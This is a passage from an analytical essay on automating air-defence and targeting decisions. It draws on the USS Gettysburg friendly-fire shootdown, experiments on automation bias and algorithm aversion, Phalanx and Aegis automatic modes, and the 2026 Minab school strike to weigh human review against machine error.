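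Several more problems arose as the last aircraft returned. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists a change of watch in the cruiser's combat information centre, a helicopter landing that reduced the cruiser's main radar coverage, another IFF malfunction, and a radar malfunction on the E-2D early-warning aircraft overhead. The new watch team did not know the IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025). Observers on the cruiser also believed all the friendly aircraft had landed.

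Two F/A-18s were still on their way to the carrier. The lead jet, which had been refuelling other jets, was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots. The second was about five nautical miles behind, descending through 5,000 feet. Both appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Several such missiles had approached the ships that night, and a jet about to land on a carrier flies low and toward the ships, as those missiles do.

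According to Shukla's chronology, the cruiser fired about a minute after detecting the two tracks. The crew of the front jet saw the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a Houthi weapon. They ejected when the missile turned toward them.

The cruiser fired at the other jet 40 seconds later by Shukla's account, or 92 seconds later according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025). AP reports that the ship stopped this missile shortly before impact. The jet's crew described turning on their afterburners, watching the missile's motor burn out and feeling the aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. If their impression was right, they may have escaped more through manoeuvre and luck than because of an abort command.

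The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft. WHRO reports that someone on the ship yelled "abort" before it fired. The public accounts don't explain what that person had noticed.

### What other people could see

Information that would have identified the jets was available elsewhere in the strike group. The front jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. At 11:25 p.m. UTC, according to Air Force Times, a lawyer on the strike group's staff saw "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly units, on what others had identified as a missile. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us."

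For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so some warnings evidently came from outside the formal chain of command. The investigators concluded that people across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

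The group operated under "command by negation", in which subordinates act as they think best unless a superior overrules them. This resembles supervisory control of a machine, because the superior's silence counts as permission. Shukla argues that command by negation suits forces whose systems are all working, and that commanders should have imposed tighter procedures once they knew about problems with IFF and the data links. Gettysburg's failure to report its IFF faults made commanders less likely to do so.

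The silence was more dangerous because the cruiser and the rest of the group had practised little together. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned joint exercise from ten days to two. Shukla reports that the crew had only a couple of printed slides from the strike briefing, with nothing on the plan for the defending fighters.

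### When silence stops being evidence

Investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

A calculation shows how much that belief could matter. Suppose that, before checking IFF, a crew thinks an approaching object is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet. A missile never replies, and a friendly jet fails to reply 2% of the time. If the ship's IFF is working, silence raises the probability of a missile to 98%. If the ship's IFF is broken, no aircraft will appear to reply, so silence is not evidence of a missile and the probability stays at 50%.

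A crew that doesn't know about the fault will act on the 98% estimate and make the same mistake about the next jet. It may become more confident the second time, because two missiles seem more like an attack than one. Public accounts of the investigation describe the conditions for this error: a faulty IFF, a new watch that did not know about the fault, and several friendly aircraft approaching together. They do not give the crew's actual estimates.

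A program that relied on its IFF without checking it would make the same mistake. To avoid this, it would need a reliable estimate of its own condition as well as of the objects outside. It could, for example, check whether aircraft it had already identified, such as the E-2D, were still replying. If they all stopped at once, the fault would probably be on the ship.

This would be a good use of automation, since a program would still have a record of the day's eleven failures after the watch changed. But old data on the display can make a failed system look as if it is working, and the IFF equipment may work perfectly while the matching of IFF to CEC fails. The designers would have to anticipate each of these cases and decide what the system should do after detecting a fault. If it held fire, a real cruise missile could reach a carrier with several thousand people on board.

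### Which of the faults shared a cause

The misidentifications of the two jets the cruiser fired at were almost certainly correlated. Both jets were flying the same route to the same carrier, and the same crew saw them through the same faulty equipment. The misidentification of the third aircraft was probably correlated with these, although less is public about it. Counting the three as separate mistakes would overstate how often the crew and its equipment failed, and understate how much damage one fault could do.

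The IFF fault also extended beyond the Gettysburg, TWZ reports. A Navy officer said the problem with how IFF worked with other systems "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". More than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region. The Navy has since spent over $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, but it also describes the IFF malfunction. Those accounts are hard to reconcile unless "mechanical" excludes electronics and software.

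The relationship between the IFF, CEC and Link 16 problems is less clear. A failure to match IFF replies to CEC tracks is a fault in the connection between the two systems, so it can disable part of both at once. The degradation that Business Insider describes might also have affected Link 16. But the public accounts do not establish a single cause for all three problems, and the three-hour Link 16 outage had ended more than two hours before the cruiser fired. That outage may have left the crew with outdated information about which aircraft were flying, or the later, shorter losses of the link may have mattered more.

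The helicopter landing, the E-2D's radar malfunction and the change of watch seem to have coincided with the IFF failure without causing it, but each removed something that might have exposed the error. Some of the timing may not have been pure chance, since aircraft return and tired crews hand over as a long fight winds down.

Coincidences like these are also less unusual than they seem. If four unrelated problems are each present 10% of the time, all four will be present at once for one hour in every 10,000. Thirty ships at sea accumulate 10,000 hours in about two weeks, so a fleet should expect such combinations even if no single captain has seen one.

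### A better network or a more cautious one

Advocates of automation can reasonably treat the case as an argument for repairing the network. Part of the group had the correct identification, and a working connection might have put it on the cruiser's screens before anyone fired. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the cruiser had deficiencies in its IFF and in the system that reports friendly units' precise positions and identities, which he thought might cause it to misidentify aircraft. A software fault is also easier to fix permanently than a tired crew's habit.

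Like Flight 752, the Gettysburg shootdown is a better argument for improving the network than for letting it decide to fire. An automatic system on the ship would have received the same two unknown tracks. It would probably have engaged both, and the third aircraft too, if its rules had let it fire on any fast, low object that did not reply and it could not detect the IFF fault.

The Navy placed most of the blame on Hodges. Investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", because the information available to him, taken as a whole, did not support it. They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. The case is evidence against this crew as well as its equipment, and gives premise 3 some support as a comparison with people. But the person who yelled "abort" was also part of that crew. That person and the lawyer who noticed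 the blue tracks, who was not directing the air defence, were valuable because they had looked at the situation differently.

### One crew and a fleet

Human errors can spread much as software faults do. Many of the Gettysburg's crew seem to have believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed and that IFF was working. WHRO reports that some of the crew had been on duty for more than nine hours, and fatigue tends to affect everyone on a long watch. Crews on different ships can also make the same errors, because they attend the same schools and follow the same doctrine.

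People on different ships have still usually seen different things and spoken to different people, and the crews of Sides and Vincennes judged the same airliner differently. Identical programs with the same data and settings will normally produce the same answer.

Suppose that 100 ships each have a 1% chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft in a year. If their errors are independent, there will be one shootdown a year on average, and five or more in the same year only about once in 300 years. Now suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that one software fault will lead all 100 ships to shoot down a friendly aircraft. The average is still one shootdown a year, but on average 99 years in every 100 will have none and one will have 100. The two fleets would look equally safe if compared by their averages, and in almost any short trial the fleet with the shared fault would look safer.

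Real software faults are rarely this extreme, because they usually take effect only in particular circumstances. The Aegis fault existed across the fleet, but the accounts of the investigation describe only one cruiser shooting down an American jet. The other ships may never have encountered the same combination of problems, or their crews may have noticed that an "unknown" aircraft was friendly and held fire. If crews often did so, automating the decision to fire would remove a safeguard that accident statistics don't record.

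A shared fault is also harder for commanders to deal with once they discover it. They can replace or retrain one poor crew while the others keep working, but if every ship has the same fault, they must either accept the risk everywhere or restrict the whole fleet, much as the Air Force restricted Patriot in 2003. Shukla reports that the Gettysburg shootdown led to a sharp reduction in flight operations and tighter air-defence procedures.

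Corrections can spread through a fleet as well. By March 2024, the Navy and Lockheed Martin had already fielded software updates for destroyers fighting the Houthis (Eckstein, 2024, *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*). Once engineers find a fault, they can remove it from every ship, whereas each new crew has to learn the same lesson again. After the shootdown, the Navy repaired Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. Software's advantage is greatest when someone finds the fault before it causes a disaster.

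Using different programs on different ships would reduce the risk of a common fault, though probably by less than if the programs' errors were independent. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 versions of a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Students at two universities had written the versions separately from the same specification. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. The programmers had found some of the same parts of the problem difficult.

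## Whether a human check catches machine errors

Premise 4 is that a person supervising the machine adds too little to justify the delay. The American military officially takes the opposite view. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as writing in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This policy is reassuring only if those humans can tell a bad recommendation from a good one in the time they have.

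### What a check has to achieve

A human reviewer can stop wrongful attacks but can also block valid ones. Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are wrongful, and the reviewer stops half of the wrongful ones but also blocks 2% of the 980 valid ones. The review then prevents 10 wrongful attacks and lets about 20 real threats through. It is worthwhile only if a wrongful attack is at least about twice as bad as a missed threat.

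Only about a third of this reviewer's objections are correct, but the check would still easily be worth having if the wrong targets were airliners and most of the missed threats were small drones that another gun could still hit. It might not be if the missed threats were ballistic missiles aimed at a barracks. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT, Bertuccelli (2004) compared fewer than 10 deaths from shooting down a friendly aircraft with possibly thousands from a missed missile. Both figures are rough, since an airliner carries hundreds of people and most missiles that get through kill far fewer than a thousand.

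The break-even point also depends on how often the machine is wrong. Here the reviewer's skill stays the same throughout:

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Wrongful attacks prevented | Real threats let through | The check pays if a wrongful attack is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | about 20 | 20 times as bad as a missed threat |
| 20 | 10 | about 20 | 2 times as bad |
| 180 | 90 | about 16 | 0.2 times as bad |

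The last row uses the error rate of American Patriot engagements in Iraq in 2003. At that rate, the check would be worthwhile even if missing a threat were five times as bad as a wrongful attack. In the top row, the machine is so accurate that the same reviewer would usually do more harm than good. Premise 4 is therefore much easier to defend for a very accurate machine, provided someone has established its accuracy in the kind of fight it is in.

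Delay makes human review even harder to justify. If 5% of the valid engagements that the reviewer approves come too late, another 48 threats get through in the 1,000-engagement example, and a wrongful attack would have to be almost seven times as bad as a missed threat for the review to be worthwhile. But if the machine detects the threat a minute before it has to fire and the reviewer needs ten seconds, the delay may not let any more threats through.

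### Why reviewers approve mistakes

Suppose the machine labels an object approaching a port as a hostile drone, the operator approves the shot, and the object turns out to be a friendly jet. The operator may have stopped noticing things after watching an almost empty screen for six hours. This loss of vigilance also affects people who have no automated help. Or the operator may have been alert but had stopped monitoring the machine closely because it had been right for weeks, which psychologists call complacency.

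In automation bias, the operator relies on the machine's label instead of checking other available evidence, such as a flight plan on the next screen. It overlaps with complacency, but it also includes cases where the operator looks at contrary evidence and discounts it. An operator who accepts a wrong label may still have been right to trust the machine. If the machine labels 99% of such tracks correctly and the operator alone would label 80% correctly, following the machine is a sensible policy, even though it will occasionally kill someone by mistake.

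Each of these causes needs a different remedy. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can lead people to misunderstand why users make errors with computer support. Organisations then tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes.

In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka published the best-known experiment on automation bias with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. It was designed to separate automation bias from ordinary inattention. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

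Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), while students with it missed 2.44 (41%). Both groups had the same gauges and faced the same events, so general inattention cannot explain the difference. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map on the same screen contradicted those instructions. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

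They did this even though they estimated that only about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct. The true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They gained about 11 correct responses where the aid worked and lost about six where it failed. The students would have been better off without the aid if each event where it failed mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as each event where it worked.

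Comparing the supervised aid with the aid alone is more relevant to premise 4. Alone, the aid would have been right about 88 of every 100 events, and the students who supervised it added less than one correct response to that total. They corrected nearly half of its 12 errors but failed to respond properly to about five of the 88 events it had handled correctly.

This is good evidence that a person can contribute very little, even with perfect information on the screen. It may not apply directly to weapons, though, because the students had to carry out each instruction by hand while steering, and some of their failures were probably slips that a reviewer with only a veto could not make. But a veto is also useless against a threat the machine fails to report. The students resisted only about 35% of the wrong instructions, which is the most relevant result for a reviewer of proposed attacks.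 At that rate, the reviewer in the first example would prevent seven wrongful attacks instead of 10.

### When people trust the machine too little

More recent studies, several of them with military participants, often find that people are reluctant to follow a machine. These studies build on a 2022 experiment. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that experiment, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a picture of an aircraft and decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

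Participants changed their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after 20% of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice trials, barely better than guessing, and many had little reason to keep their first answer.

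Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. Cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of all the easier trials analysed, including those in which the advice was correct, and the public did so in 9.0%. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for practice scores and background.

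The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they included only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant. But the cadets completed 1,180 easier trials, and an algorithm advised them in about 44% of all trials. At that rate, about 520 of the easier trials would have included advice, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet's correct first answer. A cadet who kept that answer would have counted as rejecting good advice.

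This makes the study weak evidence that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The difference between cadets and the public in following bad advice is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain because the cadets had more training in AI and were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public.

The cadets also responded sensibly to information about testing, changing their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly completed extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. It made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

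*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest of the recent military studies, was published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. It tested a close replica of a real AI system that supports targeting decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, an unwarranted reluctance to use a machine's advice. This aversion was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage. One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), adds that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, and argues that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence.

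These results seriously challenge the idea that soldiers simply approve whatever a computer recommends, but approving fewer recommendations is not the same as catching mistakes. Suppose a distrustful reviewer stops 16 of the 20 wrongful attacks in the first example but also blocks 20% of the valid ones. The check then lets through about 196 real threats, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful attack is at least about 12 times as bad as a missed threat. Commanders may want such caution when collateral damage would be high, but it could be disastrous in a missile attack.

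People's statements about trust are also a poor guide to their behavior. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of the participants advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. Skitka's students also underrated their aid, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) found the opposite of the Israeli result. Participants in a simulated drone mission decided whether people they had seen only briefly were enemies or civilians, then heard a robot's opinion. When the robot disagreed, which it did at random, they reversed most of their decisions, and their accuracy fell.

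People may rely on a machine when their own evidence is poor or their attention is elsewhere, and resist it when they can judge for themselves or when a decision clearly puts civilians at risk. That would reconcile these findings, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. If this explanation is right, an air-defence operator with a symbol on a screen and a few seconds to act probably has more in common with Holbrook's participants than with an officer considering a planned strike.

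### Patriot crews trained to trust the system

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane commanded Fort Bliss, where the Army trained its air defenders. Hawley's team at the laboratory spent much of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train.

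They found that boredom was only part of the problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had staffed Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and trained them less. It often gave inexperienced soldiers key positions in the control stations. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for teaching "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. Crews practised fighting an air battle much as they practised setting up their equipment, and because they were good at the routines, they believed they were ready for combat. Hawley describes an organisational culture that emphasised "trusting the system without question".

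Hawley concludes from this experience that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Air-defence units had worked for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it. Hawley writes that, in practice, officials considered the requirement met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

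A crew's approval can be a weak check on machine errors, partly because the crew needs to understand how the software classifies tracks to recognise its mistakes. Automation also often leaves them with less practice in the skills they would need to take over. A more automated system may therefore require more training, although its buyers expect to need less.

The Patriot evidence supports premise 4 as a description of crews in 2003, but it is much weaker evidence about what better-trained crews could do. One battery in Iraq examined the flight data behind a false missile label and held its fire. Hawley's study is also a case study of one system, with no comparison group of well-trained crews.

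But Hawley is not confident that training would be enough. He writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, because they must stay alert for long periods and understand a situation they are not controlling. In the Army's 2006 test of new Patriot software, the unit completed its training events but did not reach its performance goals. Army evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for.

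In a saturation attack, a good crew would also have to know not to interfere with the machine. Knowing when to trust it is probably harder to teach than always trusting or always doubting it.

### Remove the person or restrict the machine

People who agree that human checks often fail draw two very different conclusions. Heller argues that these failures are a reason to move human control to before a battle begins. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who once flew F/A-18s for the US Navy, makes a related argument in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

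Cummings cites a 1994 case in which American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. Someone on an early-warning aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the area, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighter pilots did not know. Direct human control of each missile did not prevent the mistake. Cummings argues that people under time pressure rarely assess all the relevant information, so a last-second decision is a poor form of control. The most meaningful control comes earlier, when people decide which targets to attack and under what conditions.

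Cummings would replace human control at the final stage with "meaningful human certification", under which developers would have to prove that an autonomous weapon identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. In 2019 she thought weapons that relied on machine vision to find moving or unexpected targets were far from meeting this standard. That assessment may be out of date, but the standard does not depend on it. Her earlier article, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, similarly recommends full automation mainly for rigid tasks in which the system is unlikely to fail.

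Hawley and the Defense Science Board conclude instead that commanders should rely less on the automatic mode and make the crew's check more effective.

The experiments alone do not show which side is right. In the first example, removing a reviewer who caught no errors would save time but still leave 20 wrongful attacks. If that is too many, the commander needs a better machine, a narrower set of situations in which to use it, or a better check.

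Premise 4 therefore supports more delegation only conditionally. Cummings recognises this by requiring certification first. Hawley and the board, who propose restricting the machine, must also show that a redesigned human check would work. Otherwise, their proposal would give up some of the machine's speed for very little benefit.

### Remedies that have been tried and some that might work

The simplest remedies have a poor record. In a second experiment, Skitka had students use the same simulator alone or in pairs. Some students saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions, and some had been told during training that they must check every instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced errors, nor did adding a second crew member. In the pairs, the second student also had to solve multiplication problems, which may reasonably approximate the workload in a busy control room.

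Students taught specifically about automation bias followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. The teaching did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. If the same were true of a weapon crew, such a course might prevent some wrongful attacks but would not help the crew notice a missile that the computer had missed.

A reviewer needs data independent of the machine's, because someone who sees only the machine's conclusion has little basis for disagreeing with it. Suppose that eight of the 20 wrong recommendations in the first example come from faulty data that the reviewer also relies on. A reviewer who catches none of those and half of the other 12 prevents six wrongful attacks, and the check is then worthwhile only if a wrongful attack is more than three times as bad as a missed threat. A flight plan or a voice report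 from another unit could reveal some of the eight. But the students in Skitka's study had accurate, independent gauges and still followed most of the wrong instructions, so a reviewer also needs a reason to consult such sources.

One way to supply that reason is to have the reviewer judge the case before seeing the machine's answer. The aircraft studies worked this way, and West Point cadets followed only about 8% of the wrong advice. Skitka's students, who saw the aid's instruction first, followed 65%. The tasks were too different for the order to explain the whole gap. Holbrook's participants also decided first, yet they switched to the robot's answer when it differed from theirs. Judging first probably helps only when the reviewer has seen enough to form a well-founded view.

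**Seeded false targets.** If only 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer sees one error in every 50. Adding 80 invented errors would make that about one in 11, which might keep the reviewer looking for them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that supports this idea. It found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot training to include confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises". In 2004, Bertuccelli noted that the simulators did not train operators to handle false targets.

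Seeding could also make reviewers too suspicious. If it raised the number of wrongful attacks prevented from 10 to 15 but also raised the share of valid engagements blocked from 2% to 4%, the check would be justified only if a wrongful attack were at least 2.6 times as bad as a missed threat, up from about two. During a real attack, a crew might also dismiss a missile as another test. Seeding is therefore safer in frequent drills than in combat, although a crew that knows it is in a drill may behave differently.

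The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that trained people can use a machine's track record. Explanations are a less certain remedy. Schneier reports that explainable features reduced algorithm aversion among the Israeli participants, but a persuasive explanation could make a reviewer more willing to approve bad recommendations as well as good ones, so designers would need to measure both effects. The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* similarly found little empirical evidence for the common assumption that software that labels people and objects on a screen reduces errors.

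A displayed probability can also be wrong for the same reason as the recommendation. The crew of the Gettysburg believed that IFF was working, and a probability calculated on that assumption would have been wrong too. The display would therefore also need to show which evidence was missing.

A network that detects an object earlier lets commanders either fire sooner or check for longer. If they chose to check for longer, better sensing would be an argument for more human judgement. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder trials, but those trials had both less time and more heavily obscured pictures, so the results cannot show how much time alone mattered. Extra seconds help only if the reviewer can use them to learn something, for example by calling another unit or watching whether the object turns.

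Commanders could also give reviewers more time by sending them fewer cases. Suppose the machine flags its 100 least certain recommendations, which include 16 of the 20 errors. A reviewer who stops half of those errors and blocks 2% of the valid engagements would prevent eight wrongful attacks and let fewer than two real threats through. These cases would be harder to judge, but even if the reviewer blocked 20% of the valid engagements, only about 17 threats would get through. The other 900 engagements could proceed without delay.

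Having a human review the machine's doubtful recommendations catches errors only if the machine assigns low confidence to the recommendations it gets wrong. In 2003, the Patriot system gave doubtful tracks the same label as clear ones, so it would have needed different software to flag the doubtful ones for review.

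## From missile defence to strikes on ground targets

The case for letting a weapon fire without human review is strongest when the machine is seldom wrong and a person would have no time to find its errors. A warship's close-in gun comes closer to meeting these conditions than almost any other weapon. If a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and an anti-ship missile flies at five metres, the curve of the earth hides the missile until it is about 27 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives about 90 seconds later. Phalanx, a close-in gun used as the ship's last defence, engages at about 1.5 kilometres, when the missile is five seconds from the ship.

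### Where automatic fire works best

Phalanx has its own search and tracking radars but no system for identifying friend or foe. It checks whether an object is approaching the ship, whether its speed is within set limits and whether it could still hit. If the object meets these tests, Phalanx fires and corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets. Such simple tests work because hardly anything except a missile flies low and straight at a warship at that speed. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx to destroy a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile.

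The tests can still pick out the wrong object. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that misleads radar, against an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri with several rounds. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 that was towing its practice target. Nobody died in either incident. Both happened because friendly forces were inside the small area where the assumptions behind the tests were supposed to hold.

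Aegis missiles have a much longer range than Phalanx, so in an automatic mode they could hit aircraft that Phalanx could not reach. Paul Scharre, who interviewed Aegis instructors for *Army of None* (2018), describes how crews limit the automatic mode. They write rules in advance for which tracks the system may engage, based on factors such as speed, height and direction, and decide how much human approval each rule requires. They can save the most automatic setting for a heavy attack, and one switch blocks every launch.

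In a mass attack, an operator can't approve shots fast enough, even if each decision is quick. If 30 ballistic missiles arrive within two minutes and each approval takes ten seconds, the operator can approve shots at only 12 of them. The missiles' arcs also make them fairly easy to classify, although the false tracks in Iraq in 2003 show that classification works much better when an attack is under way.

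Attack drones are a less favourable case. The propeller-driven Shahed type flies at around 185 kilometres an hour, much like a light aircraft, so its speed is weaker evidence of what it is. But a defender who detects one 30 kilometres away has nearly ten minutes to look for a flight plan or send a fighter to see it.

### How the conditions change

The table compares typical cases, and particular engagements can differ a lot from them.

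| Setting | Distinctiveness of the target | Time available | Civilians present | Means of verification | Cost of holding fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile near a warship | High: speed, height, course | Seconds | Usually none | Radar track | Possibly the ship |
| Ballistic missile salvo | High: its arc | Minutes or less | Few in the air, often many below | Several radars, launch warning | Possibly many deaths |
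| Aircraft in mixed airspace | Moderate | Often a few minutes | Airline passengers | IFF, flight plans, radio | From nothing to a lost ship |
| Vehicle | Moderate in the open, low if camouflaged | Minutes to hours | Often | Cameras, observers | Usually a missed chance |
| Building | Low: looks are weak evidence of use | Usually days or more | Often | Recent images, public records | Usually small |
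| Person | Low, and status can change | Seconds to days | Often | Close observation of conduct | Depends on the threat they pose |

The best argument for automatic missile defence is lack of time, but this doesn't apply to most buildings, which will still be there the next day. An attacker may have good reason to hurry on the first day of a war, since missiles stored in a building could be launched or moved by evening. That is a reason to check the target list before the war starts, when there may be years to do it.

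### What the software does in ground targeting

On land, the usual argument for automation is the volume of data. A satellite company's chief technology officer estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, first counts vehicles or people and flags objects of interest. Analysts then review its labels.

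According to the monitoring group Airwars, the US military first publicly linked this kind of software to particular strikes in February 2024, after attacking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Two years later, its role was much larger. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

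Accounts differ on how much the language model inside Maven contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role, in which the model scanned and summarised documents for the people planning strikes.

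A person still approved the strikes under either account, so the decision was not delegated. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted that approval alone amounts to control. A case from the first day of the war had already given most of them reason to worry.

### The school in Minab

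On the morning of 28 February 2026, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, and a local prosecutor later reduced the official count to 156.

The Pentagon has investigated but had published no findings by mid-October. Bloomberg reported then that officials would hold the report back until after the November elections (relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026)). Most of what is known comes from satellite images and from anonymous officials who described the inquiry to reporters.

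These sources agree that the data were out of date. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The New York Times (2026) reports that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that a preliminary American inquiry found officers had worked out the strike's coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. A Reuters investigation carried by The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school also had a website and had been online for years.

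An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, says that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and that its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. Senator Tim Kaine made the same complaint in a letter to the defence secretary, writing that the military had "continued" to revalidate the school as a target (Kaine (2026)).

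The Decoder also cites a report that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. A commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, so even the old images might have shown that the label was wrong if anyone had compared them with it.

Some warnings did reach the people choosing targets. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report by Cohen, describes senior commanders bypassing alerts that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

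Admiral Cooper of Central Command, however, testified to Congress that the school sat on an active cruise missile site (The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*). The Associated Press found that the school and a Guard base were inside the same outer wall, so the two descriptions may be compatible. A missile site next door would explain why planners were interested in the compound, but not why they aimed at the school.

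### What part AI played at Minab

In March, officials thought that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike on the school and that ordinary human error was more likely, according to a New York Times story that the Oman Observer reprinted as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Albergotti's sources agreed, because they thought the compound had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets.

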